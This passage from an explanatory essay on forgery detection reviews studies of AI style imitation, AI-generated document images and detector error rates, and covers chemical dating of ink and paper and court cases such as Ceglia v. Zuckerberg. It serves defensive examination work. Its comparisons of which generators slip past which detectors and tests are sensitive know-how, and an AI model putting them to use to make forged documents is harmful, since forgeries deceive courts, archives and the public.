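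Models newer than GPT-4o had similar trouble in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026). The researchers gave six models three product reviews by each of 100 people and asked for another in that person's style about a different kind of product. They counted an imitation as successful if a program that measures similarity of style scored it close enough to the samples to attribute it to the same author. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded.

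Gemini's lead came largely from copying. With simple instructions, it reproduced 743 sentences word for word from the samples. The researchers found only 58 such repetitions when they compared the reviewers' own texts with each other. An examiner with the same samples could find the copying, much as the archivists recognised Domarus in the Diaries. The 100 reviewers were also the most consistent writers in a pool of more than 2,000. Consistent writers were easier to imitate, so the success rate for ordinary people may be lower still.

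These studies tested only prompting, and there is evidence that methods requiring more effort work better. Gupta and Ishihara cite experiments by Alperin and colleagues in which imitations deceived authorship software up to 78% of the time. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested fine-tuning on literary authors. Trained writers and AI models wrote short excerpts in the style of prize-winning novelists, and readers chose the more faithful one without knowing who had written it. Expert readers strongly preferred the human imitations when the models had only been prompted. When a model had been fine-tuned on an author's complete works, the experts chose the AI version about 74% of the time. A leading detector flagged 97% of the prompted texts as AI-generated but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

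This is the strongest evidence that a model can imitate an individual. It shows that a fine-tuned model can beat a skilled human at pastiche, and so might have beaten Kujau. But because the human competitors were also imitators, it doesn't show that the model's text would pass for the novelist's own beside a genuine page.

Fine-tuning of this kind also needs a large body of the person's writing. Novelists leave one, but only a handful of Killian's undisputed memos were public, so a forger would have had very little to train a model on and an examiner would have had just as little to compare the result with. A poor imitation of an obscure officer may therefore be harder to detect than a good imitation of a famous author.

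### Checking facts and searching for anachronisms

The archivists examined facts as well as style. GPT-6 Astra scored 96 on Chronologic's knowledge questions, one of which asks what title Philip V held before he became king of Spain. Some questions have no valid answer for the period. For example, a model should decline to give the advantages of the ferrite rod antenna from the viewpoint of a 1924 radio handbook, because the device did not exist until the 1940s.

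Most of these facts can be found in reference books, but forgers tend to get more obscure ones wrong. In *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026), a test based on China's imperial examinations, leading models were competitive with history professors and doctoral students at reasoning. But when asked to explain a term or supply an exact fact, they fell far behind historians who could consult sources. The date Colonel Staudt left the Guard is such a fact, and a model would be unlikely to get it right unless the forger supplied it or the model could look it up. Neither benchmark measures how many errors a model makes when it invents a whole letter or diary.

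Models can also check texts written by others. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025), GPT-4.1 sorted possible from impossible statements about US presidents with 91% to nearly 100% accuracy. These were easy cases, each with one clear date before which the event could not have happened.

In a harder example, Chronologic gave Claude Opus 5 four sentences about sleeves and told it that two came from an American ladies' magazine of the 1870s. Claude correctly identified the other two. One was machine-written, and Claude pointed out that it named no fabric or known style, whereas a real fashion writer would have. The other was genuine but from the wrong place and time. Claude placed it in Britain between about 1825 and 1835 from words such as "pelisse" and "gros de Naples", a garment and a silk that had gone out of fashion by the 1870s.

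This resembles what Henke did with Gürtner's title, and a model could do it for every noun in sixty volumes. But it is a single published example from what the researchers call informal experiments, and Claude had been told that exactly two of the four sentences were impostors. An examiner doesn't know whether a disputed letter contains any anachronisms, and a model asked to find some may well produce plausible suspicions about a genuine letter. The model's suggestions are useful as leads, but the evidence is the dated dictionary, catalogue or official gazette that confirms them.

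A forger can run the same check first and correct what it finds. If the forger and the examiner use similar models, the anachronisms left in the document will mostly be ones that such models miss, so the examiner's search will catch a smaller share of them than it does in other texts. Sources that are not in any model's training data, such as unpublished personnel files, then become more valuable to the examiner.

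It is uncertain how far these results apply to a case like the Killian memos. The tests with period prose used mainly published writing from before 1931, and the readers were scholars of literature and history, not document examiners. A military memo is short and full of set phrases and abbreviations, so it has fewer places where a modern turn of phrase could appear. English has also changed less since 1972 than since 1880, so a model's ordinary prose may already be close to the period style. The errors most likely to expose such a memo are in its details, like the Army terms that Knox noticed. Chronologic has no questions about paperwork at a Texas air base.

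## Tests of AI-generated document images and of the tools that detect them

The forger of the Killian memos could have avoided the typeface mistake without AI. According to *Background on Document Authentication*, examiners at the time had to consider "whether computers are mimicking older typestyles", so someone who knew which typefaces a Guard office could produce in 1972 could have picked a more suitable font. The forger probably lacked that knowledge, and an image generator does not necessarily supply it.

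An image generator can draw stamps, creases, handwritten notes and the uneven light of a snapshot along with the text. The result looks like a photograph of a sheet of paper that never existed. This helps a forger because examiners can test much less on a copy than on an original, and people now routinely send each other photographs of documents.

Generators can also alter a photograph of a genuine document. *Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set, AIGDoc, for which models changed amounts, years, dates and important terms in pictures of real documents while keeping the layout and paper texture. A 1972 letter with one altered name would still have its genuine letterhead and type, so a search for anachronisms would find nothing unless the new name was too recent for 1972.

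### How accurately generators draw text and typefaces

Misspelled or garbled words used to be an easy way to recognise a generated page. *UltraText Bench* (2026) measures how far this has changed, using 432 descriptions of text-heavy images, half in English and half in Chinese, including letters, newspapers, forms and certificates. Each description gives the exact wording for four to twelve parts of the image, and an AI judge compares the generated image with that wording. The final score, out of 100, depends mostly on whether the text is correct and complete (60%) and legible (30%).

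OpenAI's GPT Image 1 scored 38. GPT Image 1.5 scored 58, though it did badly mainly in Chinese. GPT Image 2 scored 99.35 and did almost as well on the longest English texts, which average about 2,400 characters, as on the shortest.

These scores are ratings, not percentages of correct characters, and the judge gave full marks to at least one image with degraded small letters. An AI reader can also read a misspelled word as the correct one. *TextFake* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, in which a text-recognition program searched each finished image for the exact names, sums and other key details from the instructions. It found only 70.0% of them in GPT Image 2's pictures. That figure may be too low, because the images covered 28 languages and some imitated poor photographs, which the program could have misread. Spelling is probably no longer a useful way to identify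 a short typed memo in English as AI-generated.

Typefaces are harder for generators. In *Graphic-Design-Bench*, Deganutti, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked two models to draw text in a named font, either alone or in a gap in an existing design. GPT-Image-1.5 produced the right font 10% of the time for text alone and 19% in a design. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Nano Banana 2) did so 35% and 47% of the time. All the fonts came from Google's free collection, so the models had probably seen many examples of them. *FontUse* (2026) likewise says that controllable typography in generated images "remains challenging".

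Deganutti and colleagues did not test GPT Image 2, and their benchmark covers modern graphic design, so it is unknown how well the best current generators would imitate an Olympia manual typewriter or IBM's Press Roman. A model that often gets a popular web font wrong seems unlikely to reproduce the narrow "M" of Press Roman correctly, but this is only a guess based on modern fonts.

Even if an AI-generated page had the right letters, their widths could also give it away. A word processor takes the width of each letter from a font file, whereas an image generator draws pixels and can vary the widths from line to line. Phinney's comparison of line endings might then show that no single set of widths fits the page. A page supposedly from a single-width typewriter would be even easier to check, because its letters should line up in regular columns. Neither *UltraText Bench* nor *Graphic-Design-Bench*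 measures letter widths in generated text, so they don't show how often a generated page would fail these checks.

AI models are not yet good at identifying fonts either. Deganutti and colleagues showed four models about 2,500 pieces of text and asked them to name the font. GPT-5.4 did best, with 23.7% correct, and most of its correct answers were for common fonts. Tytell had to make a much finer distinction, between Times New Roman and an imitation of Times.

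Editing a real document avoids much of the difficulty with type, but when the two image models had to insert text into a marked gap, the new text often spilled over the edges and changed the design around it. An examiner could find such changes by comparing the edited picture with the unaltered one, but an unaltered picture of a disputed letter is not usually available.

Vinogradov (2026) found in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* that publicly available generators could imitate the surface appearance of identity documents but not their structural and forensic features. This result is less reassuring for documents like the Killian memos, because an office memo has no security features to reproduce.

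### Why a trace of generation is not an anachronism

Many image generators work on a compressed version of a picture and then expand it to full size. The expansion can leave faint regularities in the pixels that a person would not see. Some detectors look for these directly. Others start with a large vision model that has learned general features of images, and their developers train it to separate real pictures from generated ones. A user can also simply show the picture to a chatbot and ask. (Some companies add watermarks or signed metadata to generated images on purpose, but the detectors discussed here do not rely on them.)

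Such a trace is evidence of how someone made the image file, whereas an anachronism is evidence of when someone could have made the document. Kujau wrote the Diaries by hand, so a perfect detector would correctly classify a photograph of one as not AI-generated. It would classify a photograph of the Killian memos the same way.

Detectors could also flag genuine documents as fake. To train their own detector, Fu and colleagues needed pairs of real and fake images. They made the fakes by passing photographs of real documents through the part of an image generator that compresses and expands pictures, which leaves the words and type essentially unchanged. A detector trained this way should flag a picture of a genuine page if a generator has reprocessed it. For example, it might flag an archive's scan of a real letter from 1934 if the archive had used AI to sharpen the scan.

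Traces also stop being useful as evidence sooner than anachronisms do. Perlon did not exist in 1934, so a test for it works as well on a forgery made today as on one made in 1983. The traces in a generated image depend on the model that made it, and the next version may not leave them. Ordinary handling of the file also often destroys faint pixel patterns, while a wrong title can survive repeated photocopying.

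### AIGDoc and detectors made for photographs

Fu and colleagues first tested whether fake documents are harder to detect than other fake images. They collected 545 photographs of documents and 545 of ordinary scenes, ran both groups through the same generators, and set each detector's threshold so that it passed 95% of the genuine images. The detector DDA caught 73% of the fake scenes but only 59% of the fake documents. Another detector, B-Free, caught 65% of the scenes and 51% of the documents. The comparison is convincing because the two groups differed mainly in what the photographs showed.

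This is probably because most of a document is blank paper, which contains few traces for a detector to find. Many detectors examine only a square from the centre of the image. That works for a picture of a landscape, where almost any square has enough traces, but the centre of a letter may be the gap between two paragraphs.

The full AIGDoc set has about 27,000 synthetic images in 17 groups, made with 13 generation methods. Some are complete pages, while others are edited photographs or digital files. The researchers tested nine existing detectors on equal numbers of real and fake images, so guessing would be right half the time. PROBE did best, with an average accuracy of 70.2%, and UnivFD did worst, with 50.6%.

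Their own detector averaged 69.5% when it looked at the centre of the image and 79.1% when it looked at the part with the densest text. Training it on documents instead of ordinary photographs raised the average again, to 85.3%. But the averages conceal very large differences between generators:

| How the fakes were made | PROBE | Detector trained on documents |
|---|---|---|
| Whole page, Seedream 4.5 | 99.5% | 95.7% |
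| Whole page, GPT Image 2 | 51.2% | 83.9% |
| Whole page, Nano Banana 2 | 63.9% | 60.5% |
| Edited photograph, FLUX.1 Kontext | 50.7% | 93.5% |
| Edited photograph, Nano Banana 2 | 50.4% | 60.6% |
| Edited digital file, Nano Banana 2 | 36.1% | 50.0% |
| Average of all 17 groups | 70.2% | 85.3% |

An examiner rarely knows which generator a forger would have used, so the average is little help in a particular case. If PROBE does not flag an image, that is strong evidence that the image was not made with Seedream 4.5, but almost no evidence that it was not made with GPT Image 2.

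Some scores were well below 50%, which is worse than random guessing. The detector SICA was right only 8.3% of the time on digital files edited with another model, Qwen-Image-Edit, so it must have flagged most of the genuine files and passed most of the altered ones. Its developers designed it to detect document forgery as well as generated images, so a detector's stated purpose doesn't reliably predict its performance.

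### TextFake and the difference between a flag and a pass

TextFake is broader but focuses less on paper documents. Half of its 20,000 images are real and half are generated. In each half, about 80% are screenshots and the rest show pages. Zhang and colleagues matched the two halves by topic and type of scene, removed the file metadata and saved every image in the same format, so that a detector could not rely on irrelevant differences. GPT Image 2 made the fakes in the main set.

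None of the 14 specialised detectors or three general AI models reached 80% accuracy. But accuracy combines two kinds of error, flagging genuine images and passing generated ones, that matter differently to an examiner. The last two columns below give likelihood ratios calculated from the published error rates. The ratio for a flag is how many times as often the detector flags a generated image as a genuine one, and the ratio for a pass is how many times as often it passes a genuine image as a generated one.

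| Detector | Accuracy | Genuine images passed | Generated images flagged | Ratio for a flag | Ratio for a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAPL | 79.3% | 82.5% | 76.2% | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.3% | 98.8% | 50.9% | 42 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.6% | 97.4% | 37.8% | 15 | 1.6 |
| DFFreq | 66.0% | 99.6% | 32.5% | 81 | 1.5 |
| AIDE | 32.2% | 57.7% | 6.8% | 0.2 | 0.6 |

GAPL was the most accurate detector, but a flag from DFFreq is much stronger evidence that an image is fake, because DFFreq almost never flags a genuine one. DFFreq also misses two thirds of the fakes, so its failure to flag an image is only weak evidence that the image is genuine. The same is true of a search for anachronisms that finds none. AIDE flagged genuine images about six times as often as generated ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are no longer their developers' best models, and newer ones may do better.

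DFFreq's ratio of 81 holds only for clean files. Zhang and colleagues also tested images with ordinary damage, such as recompression and the patterns that appear when somebody photographs a screen. DFFreq flagged nothing with one kind of damage, and with another it flagged 99.6% of the generated images and 98.8% of the genuine ones, a ratio of about 1. GAPL also fell to near chance in some of these tests. The Killian memos had been copied, faxed and scanned before the public saw them, and an examiner could learn very little about a file with a history like that from a detector's published error rate.

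The researchers give two main reasons for the poor results. One is that the edges of printed letters resemble the fine patterns that detectors look for, which makes those patterns harder to find. Results from a single generator support this, as GPT-5.4 detected 93.3% of GPT Image 2's fake natural scenes but only 37.8% of its text-heavy fakes. They also think that generators that draw text more accurately leave fewer traces. Of the four generators compared, GPT Image 2 rendered names and numbers best and was the hardest to detect for five of six detectors. Four generators are too few to establish a rule, and Seedream 5 Lite fits the pattern poorly, since it ranked second for accuracy but the general AI models still recognised its images easily.

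Fu and colleagues dispute the explanation about letters, because in their tests denser text usually made fakes easier to recognise. They argue that detectors tend to give lower scores to text-heavy images, whether real or fake. A detector with a fixed threshold then misses more fakes, even though it still scores them higher than genuine pages. With the usual threshold, B-Free caught 55% of fakes in blank areas and 45% in the densest text. When they adjusted the threshold for each kind of area so that 95% of genuine images passed, it caught 43% and 59%.

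This probably explains only part of the disagreement. The pixel-based detectors in TextFake also did poorly on a measure that does not depend on a threshold, so changing the threshold would not have made them perform well. The two groups also tested largely different detectors.

If Fu and colleagues are right about thresholds, an archive that wanted to use a detector on typescripts from the 1930s would first need to test it on typescripts known to be genuine from that decade, photographed in the same way. Handwriting examiners likewise need genuine samples for comparison.

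### How well people recognise generated documents

In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 people without forensic training to distinguish real from AI-generated pictures typical of consumer disputes, such as images of damaged goods and receipts. Each person judged ten real and ten generated pictures. Overall they were right 64.8% of the time, but they identified only about half of the images from the two best generators.

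Receipts and lists were the category closest to disputed documents. People missed 29.1% of the fakes, fewer than their average, but also called 51.3% of the real ones fake. They were therefore only about 1.4 times (70.9 ÷ 51.3) as likely to call a generated receipt or list fake as to call a real one fake. People seem to have been suspicious of receipts and lists in general without being much better at telling real from fake. They could not zoom in on the images, which an examiner would do.

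Four AI models judged the same collection and never labelled a real picture as fake, but on average they detected only 5.9% of the images from the hardest generator, Gemini 3 Pro Image. The models made similar mistakes to one another but largely different ones from people, so adding a person's opinion to a model's helps more than adding a second model's.

In *SynCred-Bench* (2026), 20 students caught 60.2% of AI images that looked credible and wrongly flagged 35.8% of the other images. Taking the majority vote of five students reduced the false alarms to 27.0% but hardly increased the number of fakes caught. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, concludes that people on average do not reliably beat chance at detecting AI-generated content and do worse with text than with images.

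### Synthetic handwriting

Programs that imitate handwriting fooled ordinary viewers well before the current image generators appeared. For *GANwriting* (2020), 200 people judged whether single words came from a person or a machine, and they were right 49.3% of the time. The figure in *Spatio-Temporal Handwriting Imitation* (2020) was 58.7%. However, *MSF-DiffDet*, which describes a detector for newer synthetic handwriting, calls the early imitations easy to identify. Both may be true, because repetition and oddly joined letters are harder to notice in a single word than on a whole page.

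A forger of the Diaries would have needed a convincing imitation of Hitler's handwriting, not just convincing handwriting. In *SLOGAN* (2022), volunteers judged whether samples matched a given writer's style. They accepted 71.9% of the genuine samples and 61.4% of the generated ones, so their acceptance was very weak evidence that a sample was genuine.

Generated handwriting is less likely to pass a check by software. *InkShield* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used two programs to compare generated handwriting with samples from many writers. The programs ranked the imitated writer first 11.94% of the time and in the top five 36.52% of the time. The generator had captured some of the writer's style, but usually not enough for the programs to rank that writer first. The samples came from ordinary people, and a forger with a larger collection of somebody's writing might do better.

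Tests of volunteers and software cannot show what a trained examiner would notice. In June 2025 OSAC, the body that coordinates forensic standards in the United States, approved a statement titled *Implications of Artificial Intelligence-generated handwriting/signatures and the effect on handwriting examinations*. It gives high priority to finding out whether examiners can distinguish AI-generated handwriting from natural writing, which OSAC says no research has examined. OSAC is especially concerned with copies, where an examiner has no ink or pen pressure to look at. The accuracy study by Hicklin and colleagues does not answer the question, because real people wrote its samples.

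There is a little research on AI-forged signatures. *Generative adversarial network for falsification of handwritten signatures* (2025), in the Journal of Forensic Sciences, describes a model built to forge signatures from a few examples, so that the researchers could test whether traditional examination still worked. Examination did work, but mostly because the generated signatures were of poor visual quality, which the researchers expect could improve. Rejecting a signature because the image is blurred does not show that the strokes are wrong, and copies of genuine signatures are often blurred too.

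### What nobody has tested

AIGDoc and TextFake contain mostly modern kinds of document, such as invoices, receipts and screenshots, although AIGDoc also contains books and newspapers. Both benchmarks score a detector only on whether it recognises an image as generated, not on whether it notices that a typeface, letterhead or official title does not fit the date on the page. A generated letter of June 1934 would count the same whether it gave Gürtner his correct title or his later one.

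None of the studies described here is a blind trial with historical documents. The scholars who compared genuine and generated Victorian prose saw only the words, and the people who judged receipts knew what a modern receipt looks like. A proper trial would mix genuine letters from one office and year with generated ones, copy them all in the same way, and give them to document examiners without revealing how many were fake. It would also have to record why the examiners rejected a letter, because an examiner who relied on blurred signatures or odd pixels might not be able to detect the next generator's fakes, while a letterhead that was wrong for the office and year would still be evidence of forgery.

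## What a forger still needs to make a physical original

A generated picture of a letter is a file, so it has no paper or ink to test. If a forger prints it, the sheet has the properties of the forger's own paper and printer. LaPorte (2012), a forensic chemist, explains that an examiner can identify the printing process under a stereo microscope. Toner from a laser printer or photocopier sits on top of the paper as raised particles, inkjet ink soaks in and looks flat, and pen inks look different from both.

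This first look is enough to refute many dates. No office had a laser printer in 1934, so a laser-printed letter from that year would be as clear an anachronism as Perlon thread, however good its wording. To avoid this, the forger would have to copy out the generated text with a pen or an old typewriter. A memo dated 1972 is harder to judge, because offices had photocopiers by then and a sheet printed in toner could be a genuine copy, though not the typed original.

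### Marks left by printers and paper mills

Many colour laser printers add a pattern of tiny yellow dots to every page, too faint to notice in ordinary light. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, decoded the pattern from one line of Xerox printers and found that it contained the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. Dots that give the year 2024 would be very hard to explain on a letter dated 1995, even though a printer's clock can be wrong. Finding no dots means little, since black-and-white printers don't normally add them.

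Printer wear also leaves marks on the page. For example, a scratch on the drum that carries the toner prints a speck at regular intervals. If two pages supposedly printed years apart have identical specks, somebody probably printed them together. Matching wear on the Diaries' labels similarly suggested that they were made together.

The paper may contain an ingredient that can be dated. Werthmann dates the first use of thermomechanical pulp, made from steam-softened wood, to about 1960, and that of a chemically treated version to about 1975. But ordinary white copy paper has few distinguishing features. According to LaPorte, the strongest conclusion the professional standard allows from comparing two sheets is that they share a manufacturing source.

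### How chemists date ink

An examiner can ask when an ink came on the market or how long a particular stroke has been drying. To answer the first question, LaPorte removes discs of inked paper no more than a millimetre across, dissolves the ink and puts a spot of it on a coated glass plate. A solvent moving up the plate carries the dyes at different speeds and separates them into bands. If the bands match an ink in a reference library, the manufacturer's records may show when it was introduced. Two large manufacturers also put chemical tags in their ink in various years between the 1970s and the early 1990s, and another began tagging its ballpoint ink in October 2002.

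A popular ink formula can stay on sale for decades, so a forger working long after a document's claimed date could still have used an ink that was sold on that date.

The drying test is meant for that situation. More than 85% of blue and black ballpoint inks contain 2-phenoxyethanol, a solvent that goes on evaporating for months after the ink reaches the paper. The amount left in a line is a poor guide to its age, because a thick line starts with more than a thin one. LaPorte therefore takes two sets of samples from the same writing, heats one and compares them:

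loss on heating = 1 − (solvent in heated sample ÷ solvent in unheated sample)

Fresh ink loses a larger share of its solvent than old ink. In this test, a loss of more than 25% indicates that the ink is less than two years old, which could expose a forger who had recently written a letter dated 1972. After about two years the solvent evaporates too slowly to measure, so the test cannot distinguish three-year-old ink from fifty-year-old ink.

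### Radiocarbon after the nuclear tests

Werthmann said in 1987 that radiocarbon dating was too imprecise for modern paper, and this is still true of the usual method, which relies on decay. A plant takes in carbon-14 from the air as it grows, and after it dies, half of what remains decays every 5,730 years. Only 0.6% disappears in fifty years. Laboratories can barely measure so small a change, and natural variations in atmospheric carbon-14 make it harder to interpret.

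Atmospheric nuclear weapons tests created a much larger signal. By the mid-1960s they had nearly doubled the carbon-14 in the air of the northern hemisphere, and the level then fell as oceans and plants absorbed the excess. Most materials that grew in the following decades contain more carbon-14 than anything that grew in the centuries before. For a crop that grows in a single season, such as flax or cotton, the level can indicate the year of growth to within a few years. Usually two dates fit, because the level passed through the same values as it rose and again as it fell.

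Researchers at ETH Zurich demonstrated this in 2019 on a known forgery, a village scene dated 1866 that the forger had painted in 1985. Because a forger can reuse an old canvas, the researchers tested the oil that bound the paint, using less than a milligram. They dated it to either 1958 to 1961 or 1983 to 1989. Both ranges rule out 1866, and the later one includes 1985.

Paper is harder to date because trees live for decades. A sheet contains fibres from many annual rings, so its carbon-14 reflects an average of years before the mill made it. Clear excess carbon-14 in a diary dated 1934 would prove that its paper was post-war, but a sheet made in 1958 from old trees might contain no detectable excess. Carbon dating would also have been less useful on originals of the Killian memos, because paper from 1972 and paper from 2004 can both contain carbon from the nuclear tests. Carbon dioxide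 from fossil fuels, which contains no carbon-14, has since helped bring the level in the air back to roughly what it was before the tests, so a crop harvested now is hard to distinguish from one harvested in 1940.

| Method | What it dates | Useful range | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ink formula or tag | when the ink went on sale | inks since the 1920s | gaps in the library, damaged dyes |
| Solvent loss | drying of ballpoint ink | up to about two years, disputed | storage conditions, no agreed error rate |
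| Radiocarbon decay | growth of a plant or animal | older materials | error above fifty years for modern paper |
| Radiocarbon from nuclear tests | growth of a plant or animal | after about 1955 | two possible dates, mixed tree rings |
| Pigments, fibres and brighteners | when manufacture began | varies by material | early trials, contamination |

### Forgers who had old materials

Forgers can sometimes obtain materials of the right age. The Vinland Map, which Yale University presented to the public in 1965, is supposed to be a fifteenth-century world map drawn before Columbus's voyage, and it shows part of the North American coast. Radiocarbon dates its parchment to about 1434, so testing the parchment alone would not have exposed the forgery. Newser's *'The Vinland Map Is a Fake'* reports that Yale's researchers matched wormholes in the map to those in a medieval encyclopedia once bound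 with it. The parchment was probably a blank sheet at the front of that volume.

The map's ink was modern. According to The Analytical Scientist, an analysis in the 1970s had already found anatase, a form of titanium dioxide first used commercially in the 1920s. That analysis covered only small spots, which a defender could attribute to contamination or later retouching. For the study Yale published in September 2021, conservators and scientists scanned the entire map with X-ray fluorescence, which identifies chemical elements without removing a sample. Yale Daily News' *Yale releases new study proving — again — that the so-called oldest map* describes this as the main advance over the earlier work. The scan found titanium throughout the lines and text, which retouching is very unlikely to explain.

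Smithsonian Magazine says only that titanium "became popular" in the 1920s, but some earlier use would make no difference with a margin of almost five hundred years. The researchers also found that somebody had altered a note on the back to make the map look more authentic, which is evidence of deliberate deception but doesn't identify the forger.

Unlike the map's forger, Mark Hofmann, a dealer in Utah, used ink of a period type as well as old paper. In the early 1980s he sold forged documents on early Mormon history to the Mormon church and private collectors. The most notorious was the "Salamander Letter", dated 1830, which gave an embarrassing account of the church's origins. Specialists who examined it before the criminal investigation began found no sign of forgery. In October 1985, with his debts growing and another deal about to collapse, Hofmann killed two people with bombs. He pleaded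 guilty in 1987 to the murders and to fraud.

George Throckmorton and William Flynn, the examiners who worked for the prosecution, noticed microscopic cracks in the ink of the suspect documents. They looked at many other papers from the same decades and found the cracking only on ones that Hofmann had handled. The cracks came from what he had done to the ink, not from an ingredient unknown in 1830, so they were evidence of forgery but not an anachronism. A library of materials and dates would not have revealed them. The examiners needed genuine papers of the same age for comparison and a reason to suspect Hofmann.

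### The contract in Ceglia v. Zuckerberg

In a lawsuit against Facebook, chemists for both sides tested an office document with modern methods. Paul Ceglia, a businessman from New York State, sued the company and its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, in June 2010. He relied on a two-page contract dated 28 April 2003. According to his *Plaintiff's Objection to the Report and Recommendation of the Magistrate Judge*, he was to pay $1,000 for half of "The Face Book". Page 1 had a handwritten insertion with two sets of initials, and page 2 had the signatures.

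LaPorte, hired by Facebook, sampled ink from the one-line handwritten insertion in August 2011. The ink lost 66% of its solvent when heated in one test and 62% in another. He concluded that it was "highly probable" that the line was no more than twenty-four months old. He could not date the signatures, which contained too little solvent, or the initials, which yielded too little ink.

Larry Stewart, a former director of the Secret Service laboratory, replied for Ceglia. He had published an early study of solvent loss in 1985, but in *Declaration of Larry F. Stewart* he argued that the method was not ready for court because it had no known error rate and no two laboratories dated ink by solvents in the same way. Other specialists put the limit at six months, or even three to four. Perfumes and insecticides could contaminate a sample with the same solvent. Another group of researchers recommended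 three runs per sample, but LaPorte had done two. In another part of the filing, *Ceglia v. Zuckerberg et al*, Stewart adds that the contract had reportedly been in an unheated house, where cold would have slowed the drying. LaPorte accepts that extreme cold has this effect.

Neither man was a disinterested judge of the other's work. They were former colleagues, and LaPorte had testified at a perjury trial in which Stewart was acquitted. Stewart complained that LaPorte's firm profited from the test.

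Stewart's objections are a good reason to distrust an exact two-year limit. They are less persuasive as a defence of the 2003 date, because the contract was supposedly eight years old. The cold could explain the result only if it kept the ink fresh for most of that time, and Stewart would need tests on ink stored in such conditions to show that this is possible.

Stewart himself pointed out that the contract was known to have existed for more than a year before LaPorte tested it. If ink dries within six months, as the shorter limits imply, this ink should have been dry even if Ceglia had forged the contract just before suing. Either this ink stays fresh for longer than the sceptics thought, or somebody wrote on the tested sheet after the lawsuit began. Facebook argued that more than one physical version of the contract had existed, which Ceglia denied.

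LaPorte also supported his date with a weaker comparison. The insertion contained 4.3 times as much solvent as Ceglia's signature and 5.1 times as much as Zuckerberg's, which in his view could not happen if all three were equally old. But he had also found that each was written in a different ink, and the inks need not have started with the same amount of solvent.

The experts disagreed about the paper and toner too. LaPorte measured each page in eight places and found average thicknesses of 0.0042 and 0.0043 inches. He called the difference statistically significant, but it is no larger than the stated accuracy of his micrometer. His findings that the pages differed in chemistry, opacity and reaction to ultraviolet light are better evidence of separate sources. Ceglia's fibre expert found the two pages "consistent with coming from the same mill and production run", which need not contradict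 LaPorte, since different mills can use similar fibres. LaPorte also found that toner samples from the two pages dissolved and spread differently, but Stewart found no difference.

Different paper or toner would have supported Facebook's suggestion that somebody had replaced page 1, but it would not have dated either page, since an office can change paper in the middle of a print job. Ceglia's side pointed to a faint impression on page 2 that seemed to match part of the handwritten insertion on page 1. LaPorte replied that even a perfect match would show only that page 1 was on top of page 2 when somebody wrote the insertion, whether in 2003 or 2010.

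The clearest physical evidence came from changes to the contract during the lawsuit. Tytell, who had examined the Killian memos, examined the contract for Facebook. The handwriting was black in scans that Ceglia's own experts made in January 2011, but pale brown when Tytell scanned the pages at 9:18 on 14 July, as he recounts in *Report on Examination of Documents in the Matter of Ceglia v. Zuckerberg* (2012). Under ultraviolet light, the backs of the pages glowed brightly and the fronts hardly at all, except for two small rectangles at the top of each. Strong light destroys the optical brighteners that make paper glow, so he concluded that clips had covered the rectangles while the rest of the page was exposed.

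Ceglia blamed the fading on Facebook's experts, who he said had used ultraviolet lamps too much. But the fading already appears in scans made before their examination began, and his explanation doesn't account for the unfaded rectangles. An ingredient that had helped to date the Diaries was useful here because it was missing from some parts of the document and not others.

Ceglia's lawyers argued that only a jury could settle the experts' disagreement, according to Fortune (2012). The magistrate judge instead recommended dismissing the case as a fraud and treated LaPorte's date as unchallenged. This gave the test too much credit, since Stewart had challenged it at length, although he offered no date of his own. In *Ceglia v. Zuckerberg Holder* (2015), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal and found clear and convincing evidence of forgery. It cited the ink,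 paper, toner, typeface and handwriting, along with a real contract between the two men that did not concern Facebook. It also found that Ceglia had exposed the document to intense light in an apparent attempt to age it. The result does not settle how accurate the solvent test is, because the finding of forgery did not depend on that test.

### How often anyone examines the sheet

These cases include only forgeries that somebody exposed, but they support the view that materials are still a barrier to forgery and that AI generators do not lower it. Hofmann and the forger of the Vinland Map had old paper or parchment, but they still had to add new ink, and examiners eventually found something wrong with it.

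The opposing view is that the barrier seldom matters because most disputed evidence now arrives as a file or a copy. CBS broadcast the Killian memos without having the original sheets. Ceglia began his lawsuit with an image of the contract, and Facebook's experts did not examine the paper until more than a year later. A dispute about a news story might have been over by then. Many contracts, invoices and messages never exist on paper, so a chemist would have nothing to test.

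The protection that materials offer therefore depends on the claimed date and on who is asking. A typed letter from 1934 must once have been a sheet of paper, so an archive can refuse to buy a scan and ask to see the sheet. A court can order a party to produce the original. A reporter with a deadline has less power to insist, and a source can say that the sheet is lost. Nobody would expect a paper original of an electronic invoice from last year, so the equivalent step is to ask for the file in which it was first created. The judges in Ceglia's case made a similar point about a paper contract. They would have expected an authentic one to have a master electronic copy, and there was none.

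## Fabricated evidence found in courts and the press

A court can sometimes date a document more precisely from its original digital file than from ink or paper. The clearest example is COPA v Wright, which the High Court in London decided in May 2024. Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist, had claimed since 2016 to be Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, and had brought lawsuits on that basis. The Crypto Open Patent Alliance (COPA), a non-profit organisation, asked the court to rule that he was not Nakamoto. Mr Justice Mellor agreed and found that Wright had engaged in forgery "on a grand scale" (Wortley, 2024, *COPA v Wright*).

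Three smaller cases followed. A California judge rejected videos of supposed witnesses in September 2025, the US Justice Department disowned a letter attributed to Jeffrey Epstein that December, and Italian fact-checkers exposed a magazine column attributed to Umberto Eco in October 2026. Only in Wright's case is it clear that anachronisms were decisive, and many of his forgeries were made before ChatGPT existed.

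### Later software in Wright's files

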